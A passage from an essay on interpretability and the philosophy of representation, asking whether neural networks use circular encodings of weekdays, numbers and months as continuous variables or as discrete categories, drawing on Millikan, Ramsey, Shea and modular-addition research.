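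Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, explain how a linear alignment can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Suppose the activation has a coordinate *d*, which is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, and another coordinate *s*, which raises or lowers the answer. Suppose the network never uses *d* to set *s*. The alignment can replace these coordinates with

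*u* = *d* and *w* = *s* − *kd*,

where *k* is a constant. If the researcher now swaps *u* and keeps *w*, the new value of *s* is

*s*_new = *s*_base + *k*(*d*_source − *d*_base).

Copying *u* from a sum without a carry into a sum with one lowers *s* by 2*k*. With the right *k*, the answer falls by exactly 10, as the carrying program predicts, even though the link between the carry and the answer exists only in the researcher's formula.

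They found such a false carry in Llama3.1-8B with an alignment only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The alignment used a plane in which one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and intervening along the other changed the answer. Removing the plane reduced accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. Other components might have compensated, but removing a carry that the answers depended on should have reduced accuracy more. A successful alignment therefore needs a removal test as well.

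Geiger and colleagues reply that whether a network implements a program depends on which alignments are admissible, and that this choice is best judged by generalisation and prediction. The theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside the data used to find it. New examples of the same kind are a weak test, because the alignments for random networks also succeeded on held-out sentences. The test inputs need to differ more from the original data, for example in the values they contain.

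Wurgaft and colleagues propose first fitting a curve to ordinary activations, then using position along the curve as the variable. This fixes the coordinates before the network is compared with a program, so the alignment is less flexible and less likely to produce a spurious match. It doesn't establish how downstream parts of the network use the position, because a curve can also pass through seven unrelated categories.

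### Withholding values from the reader

Suppose a network learns to add from examples that never include the number 40. If it then adds 40 correctly, it can't be looking up an answer stored for 40.

If 40 never occurs in training, nothing trains the network to place its vector at the right point on the curve. The experimenter therefore has to withhold 40 when training the layers that read the encoding, but not when training the encoding itself. Riemenschneider and Frank's combination of tasks suggests a way to do this. A network could learn to compare all the numbers from 0 to 112 but learn to add only some of them. The comparisons would give every number a position. Sums with the remaining numbers would then test whether the adding layers can use positions that are new to them.

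Published tests of circles and helices do not appear to have withheld any number from training entirely. Nanda and colleagues withheld 70 percent of the pairs when training their modular adder, which rules out a table of memorised pairs, but the individual numbers still appeared in other pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark left out numbers ending in 3 when fitting their helix, but GPT-J's training text still included them.

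The closest example may be MolmoBot's wrist. In simulation, researchers turned the wrist a full circle, past the real joint's limit. The camera images returned to their starting state, but activations in the part of the network that plans movements did not. The encoding thus continued beyond the angles a real wrist can reach. This part of the network receives the joint angle directly as a number, which makes it easy for the encoding to extend this way. The experiment didn't test whether the robot would act correctly on the new values.

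Success on one missing number would not be conclusive either, because detectors for 39 and 41 that respond to overlapping ranges may together give the right answer for 40. A wide block of missing values is a harder test, but in modular addition the block has to be wide on the circles that the network uses. On the circle of frequency 14 modulo 113, for example, 0, 8, 16 and 24 are neighbours, so withholding 40 to 49 would leave only scattered gaps. The gaps would fall elsewhere on a circle of another frequency, so the experimenter would have to find out which circles a network tends to learn before choosing what to withhold.

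Failure outside the training range would also be ambiguous. A network might add correctly by position within that range but make errors outside it because its neurons' outputs are only approximately right there.

### Results that would separate the two kinds of use

The strongest evidence for a variable would be several results from the same reader. The experimenter would intervene on this reader's input, before the network has computed the answer, and write in points between the usual values. Equal steps along the curve should change the reader's output by equal amounts, wherever the steps begin. The same rule should hold across a wide block of values withheld from the reader's training, where there are no stored answers to blend. Removing the directions that carry the value should also ruin the network's performance, which removing the false carry did not do.

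If the network read the encoding as a set of categories, the output would stay close to one stored answer over a range of positions and then change to the next. For a withheld value, the network would give a neighbouring value's answer or none. Removing the encoding would also ruin performance in this case.

Mixed results would also be informative. If the output changed smoothly between training values but was wrong in the middle of the withheld block, the most likely explanation would be a set of overlapping detectors, each with its own learned output. If the output followed the rule inside the block but not beyond the largest or smallest training value, the downstream reader would be calculating within a limited range.

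## Philosophical theories that tie representation to use

Experiments can establish how a network uses a circle, but not whether use should decide what the circle encodes. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about a broader version of this question, mostly with brains and animal signals in mind. They ask whether a physical state stands for something else because of what causes the state, what the state resembles or what uses it.

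### Information, whoever reads it

On the simplest theory, representing something is just carrying information about it, whether or not anything uses that information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature even if nobody looks at it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this view to language models. If this is right, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation, and nothing in principle stops a language model from representing the world.

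*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the idea exact by treating probing as an estimate of *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about a property. The paper also proves that a model's word vectors carry exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that different sentences always give different vectors. Processing a sentence can't add information about the property, and under this assumption it doesn't lose any either.

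Identifying one of seven equally likely weekdays takes log₂ 7 (about 2.81) bits of information in this sense. Any seven distinct points, one for each day, carry that much, whether they lie on a circle in calendar order, on the same circle in shuffled order, or at random. We therefore can't use the amount of information to distinguish a variable from a set of properties.

Defenders of information-based theories can accept this, because their theories are meant to explain what a state is about, and Tuesday's point is about Tuesday in all three arrangements. They have more trouble explaining how a state can be wrong. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense of "information", a state can carry the information that a prompt names Tuesday only if the prompt does name Tuesday, so a state cannot carry false information.

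Jerry Fodor's theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) explains how a representation can be in error without mentioning anything that later uses it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, both dogs and blows to the head cause a state X. On Fodor's theory, X means "dog" if blows to the head cause X only because dogs do, and not the other way round. When a blow causes X, the result is then an error.

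### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) distinguished the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that acts on it, and argued that the consumer's needs fix the content. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that producer and consumer have evolved together. Her theory is teleological, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines as making content depend on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. A system's function is usually what natural selection selected it to do.

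*Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007) quotes a well-known example that Millikan took from Dretske. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field leads them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them.

The magnets carry information about the magnetic field, but the bacterium's survival depends on finding oxygen-free water in the direction of the pull. In Millikan's view, the pull represents that water, not the field. If someone uses a bar magnet to lure the bacteria to the surface, the pull misrepresents where the safe water is, although it still tracks the field perfectly.

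David Papineau gives a similar analysis of monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016). On his account, a call means whatever condition makes the listeners' response good for their survival, even if that condition rarely holds. An over-cautious animal gives many false alarms, but its call still means danger because fleeing helps the listeners only when the danger is real. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* uses such signals to illustrate that how a signal is used, rather than what usually causes it, determines its content.

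When Millikan's theory is applied to a neural network, training can take the place of natural selection. Suppose a layer reads the weekday circle to work out the next day. It gives the right answer only if the point at 51.43° goes with prompts that name Tuesday, so the point represents Tuesday. This is true whether the layer rotates the circle or detects each day separately. The theory can therefore explain what the point represents without settling whether it is a value of a variable or one of seven categories.

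Millikan also required representations to map systematically onto the world, so that related representations correspond to related conditions. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argued that this requirement adds nothing to the explanation, because the consumer's function already fixes the content. A theory that distinguishes the two weekday readers has to give the relations among representations a larger role.

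### A job that a detector doesn't do

In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) argued that scientists who call a state a representation must explain how it functions as one, as well as giving a theory of its content. He named this demand the *job description challenge*. He compared it with calling a structure in the body a pump, which implies that the structure moves material from one place to another. If it only absorbs a chemical, it is a sponge, even if a theory calls it a pump.

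A compass illustrates the difference between the two explanations. The needle's position is about north because it depends on magnetic north, and the compass functions as a representation because people consult it to find their direction. Driftwood that happens to trace a route to a nearby lake represents nothing until someone uses it as a map.

Ramsey objected that Millikan leaves it unclear what it means to consume a representation inside a brain or a network, where no person consults it. He thought that Dretske's more mechanical account counted too many things as representations. According to *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey's counterexamples included a gun's firing pin, which on Dretske's account would represent whether someone had pressed the trigger, and rusting iron, which would represent water and oxygen. Ramsey regards such states as mere links in a causal chain.

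A neuron that responds only to Monday looks much like one of these links. Ramsey would probably deny that such a neuron makes the weekday circle a representation at all, while the use criterion counts the circle as a property encoding for that neuron. Philosophers with what Artiga (2026) calls liberal views accept detectors as representations. This disagreement is about how widely to apply the word "representation" and doesn't affect the difference between detecting and calculating.

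Ramsey accepted that a mechanism without a mind can use a structure as part of a model, much as people use the lines on a map. He found this role in older theories that describe thinking as symbol processing, but mostly not in theories based on neural networks. The attention heads that compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count with the line width are a possible counterexample, because the positions on the curve serve as a model of lengths.

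### Likeness as a cause of success

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) turn the idea of an internal model into a causal claim. They argue that a map helps its user because its structure resembles that of the territory. The resemblance causes the user's success if an intervention that changed only the degree of resemblance would also change how well the user succeeds. This relationship holds within limits, because a map that copied every detail would be too complex to use.

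Their main example is the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats use to find their way. Each of its *place cells* fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. If an experimenter gradually scrambled the connections between these cells, the rat should gradually get worse at finding food.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply in part to the philosopher Morgan, who had argued that structural representations work just like detectors. They point out that a detector's success doesn't depend on structural resemblance. A detector also only reacts to its input, while a system with an internal model partly controls its behaviour from within, as when a rat plans a route before setting off.

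Their test needs care on the weekday circle. If an experimenter swaps the points for Tuesday and Friday, both readers answer "Saturday" to a prompt that names Tuesday. But as with any shuffled week, storing new answers would repair the detecting reader, while no new angle would repair the rotating one. A drop in success is therefore evidence of reliance on resemblance only if relearning the labels can't reverse it.

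### Exploited and unexploited correspondence

The closest precedent for distinguishing a used circle from an idle one comes from Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. In Shea's definition, a relation *V* among physical states corresponds to a relation *H* among things in the world if

*V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) ↔ *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)),

where *f* assigns a thing to each state. On a map, *V* could be "within 5 cm of" and *H* "within 5 km of".

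Such correspondences are too common to explain much. Shea notes that, under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. He calls a correspondence *exploitable* only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to *V* and *H* matters for its tasks. The system exploits the correspondence if the correspondence also helps explain how the system performs those tasks.

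Rats exploit the correspondence between place cells and places. Before a rat sets off, its place cells fire in sequences that lead to a location where it has found food. Shea supposes that the rat compares possible sequences and follows the shortest. In this example, *V* is one cell's tendency to activate another, and *H* is the closeness of two places.

Vervet monkeys, by contrast, have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so the calls can easily be ordered by the predator's height above the ground. But the monkeys respond to each call on its own and don't use the order.

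Shea takes an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins that is even closer to the weekday circle. A driverless car steers with a pin that moves along a slot in a card, and the slot bends wherever the track does. If one centimetre of card stands for one metre of track, a car that starts 2 metres along the track has its pin at 2 cm. After the car travels 3 metres, its wheels have moved the pin 3 cm, to the 5 cm mark, where the slot bends right and the car turns right.

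The car exploits the correspondence between distances on the card and distances on the track. Shea points out that it would no longer do so if it constantly detected its location and set the pin accordingly. The card would be the same, but the car would use it only to look up how to steer at each place. The two weekday readers differ in much the same way.

| System | How it gets the next position | Does it exploit the correspondence? |
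|---|---|---|
| Car that measures distance travelled | Moves the pin along the card | Yes |
| Car that constantly detects its location | Sets the pin again at each place | No |
| Rotating reader | Moves Monday's point 51.43° round the circle | Yes |
| Detecting reader | Detects Monday and outputs the stored point for Tuesday | No |

The psychologist Randy Gallistel allowed correspondences that exist only through how a reader interprets symbols. Shea objects that a look-up table would then qualify, because similarities among its outputs would define a relation among its inputs. He requires *V* to exist independently of the reader, and the reader to be sensitive to it. The angles between weekdays exist in the activations whichever reader is used, but only the rotating reader is systematically sensitive to them.

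The use criterion differs from Shea's theory in one respect. A honeybee's dance indicates the direction of nectar, and a bee that follows the dance flies in that direction. The bee doesn't compare one dance with another, so Shea concludes that bees don't exploit the relations between dances.

But Shea doesn't regard the dances as arbitrary labels either. Dances and directions vary together, so one compact mechanism can handle any number of directions, including new ones, and a small error in the dance leads to a small error in flight. This meets the use criterion for a variable encoding, because the flight depends on the dance through a single rule. Shea reserves the term "structural representation" for cases where a relation between parts matters within a single episode. Haiku's comparison of the character count with the line width would probably qualify.

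### When size does the work

The philosopher Corey Maley approaches the same distinction by comparing analog and digital computers. In an example on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, an analog computer represents the number 29 as 29 volts and adds two numbers by adding their voltages. A digital computer represents each digit of 29 separately and adds numbers one place at a time.

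In *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), Maley argues that a representation is analog if the size of some physical property varies with the quantity it represents. It doesn't have to be continuous, though people often assume it does. A clock is still analog if its minute hand jumps from one minute to the next, and some historical analog computers had parts that moved in steps.

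The finding that weekday points behave more like seven discrete states than a continuous ring doesn't by itself make them categories, because downstream computation could still rotate the angle in seven equal steps, like a clock's hand. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argued that structural representations are simply analog ones.

However, the form of the vehicle doesn't determine how a reader uses it. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, and a person can subtract yesterday's reading of 19 degrees from today's 23. A thermostat that turns off the heating when the mercury touches a contact at 20 degrees uses the same column only to distinguish two categories, below 20 degrees and 20 or above.

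### Harding's conditions, applied to Tuesday

Jacqueline Harding developed conditions for representation specifically in language models in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describe her three conditions: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must in principle be able to misrepresent the property.

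The point at 51.43° on the weekday circle, for example, meets the information condition if it reliably occurs with prompts that name Tuesday. It meets the use condition if the model relies on this information to name the following day, which patching can test. It meets the misrepresentation condition if it could also occur when the prompt names Monday, perhaps because of noise, and lead the model to answer "Wednesday".

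The rotating reader and the detecting reader can both meet all three conditions, so Harding's use condition is weaker than the use criterion. Harding's condition requires the system to use the information, but not to operate on the relations among the values.

The two readers differ in what counts as an error. If noise moves Tuesday's activation by 10°, the rotating reader passes the shift on and the detecting reader removes it. The activation therefore slightly misrepresents the day for the rotating reader but represents Tuesday correctly for the detecting reader.

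Harding included a condition on misrepresentation because misrepresentation should explain why a system fails, just as representation should explain why it succeeds. By this reasoning, the rotating reader's small error is a reason to treat its input as a quantity. *Representation in large language models* rejects the condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers the condition redundant for its own purposes. Without it, Harding's other conditions apply equally to both readers.

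### A code that nothing reads

GPT-2 has a clear circle of months but does no better than chance at calendar arithmetic. If none of its layers uses the order of the months, the circle is not a variable encoding under the use criterion. A critic could object that an unused map is still a map, and on an information-based theory, the circle represents the months whether or not anything uses it.

The map in the drawer has an advantage over an unused circle, though, because people made the map for a purpose and know how to read it. The circle may be more like Ramsey's driftwood. Shea allows for a middle category of *potentially exploitable* correspondences, which a system could easily start to use. Some are easier to exploit than others. If the circle has the weekdays in calendar order, a new reader would have to learn only one angle to find the day three days later, but it would have to learn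 seven separate answers if the days were shuffled.

A circle in calendar order that no layer reads can therefore count as a potential variable. This potential is a property of the activations themselves, and definitions by shape and decodability are well suited to measuring it. The critic is right that the circle has something valuable before any layer reads it, but its value can't come from the information it carries, because the shuffled circle carries just as much.

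Completely idle codes may also be rare. Training adjusts a network's weights according to their effect on the output, so a structure that the network has learned probably affected its output at some stage. Even if GPT-2 doesn't use its month circle for calendar arithmetic, for example, the circle might help it predict seasonal words such as "Christmas". The exceptions include shapes that the activations inherit from the input data.

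### A reader that changes

Suppose researchers freeze the early layers of a model that looks up weekdays, then train only the later layers until they rotate the circle instead. Under the use criterion, the circle changes from a property encoding into a variable encoding. It may seem strange that an encoding can change type while its activations stay the same.

Many things change status because of something outside them. A banknote stops being legal tender when the central bank withdraws it, although the paper stays the same. Shea accepts that representations can change status in the same way. Their status depends on what the system is currently sensitive to, and learning can make it sensitive to a relation it previously ignored.

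Learning can also create the relation itself. To a small child, "one", "two" and "three" are unrelated sounds. Once the child has memorised them in order, each word tends to bring the next to mind, and the child can use this order to count.

The reply has a practical drawback, because a claim about use applies only to one version of a model and researchers have to check it again after further training. Those who need a description that stays the same while later layers change can instead describe the shape of the encoding or the information it carries. The use criterion also does not depend on how a reader came about, unlike Millikan's theory, in which history determines function. A rotation that appeared by accident in the last step of training would count immediately under the use criterion.

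### One helix, several readers

Different parts of a network can use a number helix in different ways. A neuron that detects even numbers needs only the circle with period 2, while a group of neurons that adds two numbers may use the whole helix.

An experimenter could show the difference by swapping the points for 14 and 28. The parity neuron would still correctly classify both numbers as even, but the adding neurons would compute 28 + 5 instead of 14 + 5 and give 33. The helix is a property encoding for the parity neuron and a variable encoding for the adding neurons, which would be a contradiction if being a variable were a fact about the helix alone.

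Shea describes similar cases in biology. Fireflies flash to show potential mates that a receptive female is present, and predators use the same flashes to find a small, nutritious insect. In the worm *C. elegans*, the motor signal that drives the animal forward also cancels a balancing reflex that would otherwise interfere with the movement. Shea concludes that one signal can have two contents because two systems use it differently.

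A representation with a second reader doesn't always need a second content. People can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw objects, and there is evidence that a single register in the brain records both numbers. Shea argues that this register represents number in general, because that best explains how people compare numbers across the senses. Similarly, the helix's point for 14 can represent 14 for both readers, even though they use different relations between 14 and other numbers.

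In layered networks, it is hard to describe how a representation is used without specifying which component uses it. Shea notes that a theory based on a single consumer has trouble with brains, where many systems use the same signal and signals also travel back to earlier stages. Similarly, every later layer in a transformer has access to the same residual stream.

*Representation in large language models* accepts that defining representation relative to a task is no serious fault in Harding's account, given her practical aims, but recommends that a general theory avoid it. The use criterion is relative to a component because it concerns only how a component uses an activation. This would be a defect if the criterion were meant to determine what the activation represents, since we couldn't say whether it stands for 14 until we had chosen a neuron. Making the criterion relative does mean giving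 up unqualified claims such as "the model encodes months as a variable", but these were too vague to test anyway.

The concession would be a defect if researchers could choose any reader, because they could attach a rotation to a probe and every ordered circle would then count as a variable. The reader must therefore be part of the trained network, and its output must affect performance on the task. The task matters because a component may compare positions in one kind of prompt and do nothing in another. The claim that Llama-3.1-8B's number circles are plausibly variables for 28 of its neurons in calendar questions meets these requirements.

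## When a continuous and a categorical description both fit

The use criterion assumes that there is a fact about how a reader uses an encoding. This seems safe for the number helix, because the parity neuron and the adding neurons are separate readers that compute different things. A single reader that fits both descriptions is a harder case. One researcher could describe it as rotating an angle and another as detecting categories, and both could correctly predict every number it outputs.

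### Seven detectors that rotate a circle

The detecting reader of the weekday circle had seven detectors, each with a threshold of 0.95. Suppose we remove the thresholds. Let **u**ₖ be the point for day *k*, from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and let **x** be any activation in the plane of the circle. Detector *k* computes the score **u**ₖ · **x**. If **x** is on the circle, this score is the cosine of the angle between **x** and **u**ₖ. The detector multiplies the next day's point, **u**ₖ₊₁, by the score and adds the result to the output. After Sunday, the next point is Monday's.

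Let **R** be the rotation by a seventh of a turn. Since **u**ₖ₊₁ = **R** **u**ₖ for every day, the total output is

Σₖ (**u**ₖ · **x**) **u**ₖ₊₁ = **R** Σₖ (**u**ₖ · **x**) **u**ₖ.

To work out the sum on the right, write **x** as (*x*, *y*) and let θₖ = 2π*k*/7. The two coordinates of the sum are

*x* Σ cos²θₖ + *y* Σ cos θₖ sin θₖ

*x* Σ cos θₖ sin θₖ + *y* Σ sin²θₖ.

Three identities simplify them: cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, sin²θ = (1 − cos 2θ)/2 and cos θ sin θ = (sin 2θ)/2. The seven doubled angles are also evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero, and so do their sines. This leaves 7/2 for each sum of squares and 0 for the mixed sum. The coordinates are therefore 7*x*/2 and 7*y*/2, and the bank's output is

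(7/2) **R** **x**.

Together, the seven detectors rotate every input by exactly one day. They also make it 3.5 times as long, which smaller output weights would correct. An input at 10° comes out at 61.43°, as it does from the rotating reader.

A bank like this can't work as a look-up table. Its total output is always the input multiplied by one 2×2 matrix, whatever points its detectors write, so any two of the seven outputs determine the other five. For example, the points for Tuesday and Sunday add up to 1.25 times Monday's point, so their outputs must add up to 1.25 times Monday's output. A look-up table that gave the days in a shuffled order would generally break this rule.

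A category read-out therefore needs a nonlinearity between detection and output, but not every nonlinearity is sufficient. The table shows the output direction for four versions of the bank.

| What each detector passes on | Input at 0° | Input at 10° | Input at 25.71° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its raw score | 51.43° | 61.43° | 77.14° |
| Its score, or zero if the score is negative | 51.43° | 58.34° | 77.14° |
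| The amount by which its score exceeds 0.8, or zero | 51.43° | 51.43° | 77.14° |
| A fixed signal if its score exceeds 0.95 | 51.43° | 51.43° | no output |

The second version uses a ReLU, but its output is always within 4° of a true rotation. If we added seven detectors at the opposite points, each writing in the opposite direction from its partner, the bank of fourteen ReLUs would compute an exact rotation, because ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(−*s*) = *s*. Trained networks contain similar banks. The ReLU neurons that Yip and colleagues studied double an angle almost exactly because their preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle.

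The distinction between a rotation and a category read-out depends on whether the nonlinearity discards the input's position between the categories. The third version discards this position for inputs within about 15° of a day and keeps it for those in between, so it falls between the two.

In the first version, both descriptions are compatible with the use criterion, because the criterion concerns the function that a reader computes, and listing the seven detectors doesn't change that function. Apart from the change in length, the bank satisfies *F*(*h*(*v*)) = *h*(*v* + *c*) at every angle, so the circle is a variable encoding for the bank as a whole.

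### Modular addition as a search through sets

Both a continuous and a categorical description fit small networks that do modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues explain both the Clock and Pizza algorithms in terms of sets of numbers.

A *coset*, in this setting, is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, called the modulus. For the numbers from 0 to 5, division by 3 gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and division by 2 gives {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. The *Chinese remainder theorem* applies when a modulus is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, as 6 is the product of 2 and 3. A number's remainders for the factors then determine its remainder for the modulus.

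A network could compute 5 + 4 modulo 6 by detecting cosets and having each detector support the answers in its own set. An odd number plus an even number is odd, so the answer is in {1, 3, 5}. Divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the answer is also a multiple of 3 and is in {0, 3}. The only number in both sets is 3.

Most of the networks studied use prime moduli, such as 59 or 113, which have no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. On a circle of frequency 11, for example, six steps modulo 66 make exactly one full turn, so 0, 6, 12 and the other multiples of 6 share a point and form a true coset. Modulo 67, six steps fall 5.4° short of a full turn, so successive multiples of 6 lie 5.4° apart. A neuron that responds most to 0 responds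 slightly less to 6 and less again to 12.

They proved that if a first-layer neuron's input is a sum of two such waves, the neuron is active only on approximate cosets. In their account, a network uses a few frequencies, detects approximate cosets on each circle and selects the answer that the detectors jointly support. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the account predicts.

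Other findings suggest that the sets themselves matter less than the strength of the response within them. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks with composite moduli to use exact cosets. Networks trained modulo 66 did favour frequencies that produce exact cosets, but a network often learned only one such frequency alongside others that didn't. They found no meaningful difference between neurons with the two kinds of frequency.

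The sets are also broad. In the example modulo 67, the wave for one input is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers. Knowing only that a number is in such a set may not help, as in the twelve-neuron version of the Pizza when it computes 8 + 7 modulo 12. The average of the two points lies at 225°. The six active neurons, whose preferred angles run from 150° to 300°, push towards 300°, 0°, 60°, 120°, 180° and 240°. If all six pushed equally hard, the pushes would cancel and no answer would stand out. But the two middle neurons respond almost four times as strongly as the two outer ones, so the total points to 90°, which is the correct answer, 3.

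A neuron with a large negative constant would be active on a narrower set of inputs, so membership in that set would carry more information. McCracken and colleagues use such constants to construct a network that follows the Chinese remainder theorem exactly. The coset account is therefore closest to a true category read-out when the neurons have large negative constants.

Even the original description of the Pizza algorithm uses categories. Zhong and colleagues wrote that a network can determine which pair of slices the average lies in, although the scores in their formula vary smoothly with the angle.

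Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, largely the same team as McCracken's, later described the same designs by their geometry, as discs and tori. Both accounts start from the same formula for a neuron's input, so they give the same predictions for when a neuron responds and how strongly. The later team points out that adding the matching coordinates of the two inputs turns the torus into the disc. A network that keeps the inputs separate is therefore closely related to one that adds them first, which isn't obvious from lists of cosets.

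### Ten features or one curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line can also be described as ten dictionary features or as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues describe the computation in both ways too. In the discrete description, the boundary heads work through interactions between the features for the count and those for line width. In the geometric one, each head twists the curve for one quantity to line it up with the curve for the other.

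They argue that the discrete description carries a *complexity tax*, because it breaks the computation into many pieces and leaves out how the pieces fit together. Their analysis of the heads uses 150 probes for the count and 150 for the line width, so a full table of how the probes' directions align in one head has 22,500 entries. The twist replaces most of this table with a single offset.

The features also helped Gurnee and colleagues find the mechanism. They had first tried probing and patching, with little success. They hadn't known to distinguish the line width from the current count, or that the model encodes the width only at line breaks. They learned both from the features, and only then could they look for the curves.

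Even if the two descriptions are equally accurate, the heads use the count as a variable. A dictionary feature becomes active only above a threshold, which is part of the dictionary that the researchers trained. The heads multiply the residual stream by their own matrices without applying this threshold. The ten features are a legitimate way to divide up the encoding, but for the heads they are like the weekday detectors with raw scores, because the heads still compare quantities.

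Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, provide evidence that the division depends partly on the tool. They trained five types of sparse dictionary on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionaries spread each curve over many overlapping features, a result between describing the curve with a few shared coordinates and giving each stretch of it a single feature.

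On the weekday circle, the features were selective for single days, but one type of dictionary separated the days by angle and another separated them with straight cuts. The activations came from the same model, so the model can't use all of these boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the whole group of features carries the geometry.

### Features and units of computation

Some AI safety plans rely on a catalogue of everything a network represents. They assume what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*, that a network's whole computation consists of directions that each stand for something a person can understand. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that many directions work this way, but several arguments count against the stronger one.

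A list of categories can always be made more detailed without explaining more. Suppose a network sorts twenty pictures of the red and blue squares and circles in the Apollo Research example. We could describe the network using the twenty individual pictures, the four kinds of object, or the two properties, colour and shape. All three descriptions are accurate for these pictures, and a large enough dictionary might produce the first. They range from memorised examples, through separate cases, to the operations the network performs.

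Some intermediate results may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A researcher would struggle to interpret a feature like this by looking only at the inputs that activate it. A direction that several downstream components use, like the number helix, may also need more than one label.

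Finally, a system can act on something that it never explicitly encodes. A chess program may prefer one move because it has searched thousands of positions, even if no single activation contains that reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of representation tacit. A neural network could similarly behave as if it tracked a quantity that no layer encodes. The use criterion would not apply in that case, because it requires an encoding to read.

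Categories are still useful. If a network treats all red squares alike, a researcher can test four cases instead of every picture. A list may be the best description of facts that a model has memorised, such as the birthdays of celebrities. But a feature can be useful to a researcher without being a unit that the network computes with.

### Every finite computation matches a table

A more general argument would make the distinction meaningless. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited input length, so it can receive only finitely many inputs, and a table can match its behaviour exactly. If every rotation can also be written as a table, asking which one the network uses seems pointless.

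The premise is true, but the table may be impossible to build. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a similar argument about a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Such a table would work, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A table for addition likewise grows exponentially with the number of digits. A table for adding two numbers modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, while one for two numbers of up to 100 digits has about 10²⁰⁰, far more than any network could store. A network that adds such numbers reliably must be using some shorter method.

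Size also matters for explanations. Earlier researchers had checked what the neurons in a modular adder do by running every possible input. Yip and colleagues call this a null interpretation because it doesn't explain how the neurons produce their outputs. Their own account let them bound the neurons' errors without trying every pair of inputs.

This reply is weak for small tasks. A table of the next day for each weekday has seven points, or 14 coordinates, and a 2×2 rotation matrix has four numbers. A network could easily store either, so we can't infer from the size of the table which one it uses.

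A second reply is that the network generalises. Nanda and colleagues' modular adder correctly answers pairs it never saw in training. The addition of angles explains why those answers are correct, but a table of all the network's answers does not, because training didn't supply the entries for the unseen pairs.

A third reply concerns what happens between input and output. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the argument fails because implementing a particular automaton strongly constrains a system's internal organisation. Two systems can give the same answers and still differ internally. For example, Llama-3.1-8B computes 14 as an intermediate step between "six months after August" and "February",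 whereas a lookup table goes directly from the question to the month.

### Every answer is a token

The other general argument is that a language model has to choose one token from a fixed list, so its computation always ends in a category. Perhaps everything before that only prepares for the choice, and a continuous description is just a convenient summary.

But a final choice doesn't make the earlier steps categorical. A digital thermometer can measure temperature as a voltage and convert it to digits only for the display. The argument also doesn't cover networks whose outputs are movements, such as the one that controls MolmoBot's arm.

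Classification networks provide more direct evidence. In *neural collapse*, training on equally common classes eventually makes the classes' average activations equally far apart. With 97 classes, this requires 96 dimensions. If the output categories determined a network's structure, a network trained on modular addition with 97 possible answers should develop the same arrangement.

In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) instead found a circle in two dimensions. They trained a small network to add modulo 97, using labels that didn't indicate which answers were neighbours. The input embeddings and the weights for the 97 answers both ended up on circles.

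They explain the circle as a trade-off. Spreading the classes over 96 dimensions separates them better, but the resulting improvement in the loss stays below a fixed limit however many classes there are. The circle needs much smaller or simpler weights, and this difference grows in proportion to the number of classes. Since training usually penalises large weights, it favours the circle once the penalty exceeds roughly one divided by the number of classes. Tan and colleagues also proved that even spacing is the best arrangement in two dimensions, but they assumed the two dimensions rather than deriving them.

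Even at this network's last step, each answer's score depends on the angle between the activation and that answer's weights. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer therefore score almost as high as the right answer. These graded scores become a category only when the highest one is chosen.

### Choosing between two descriptions

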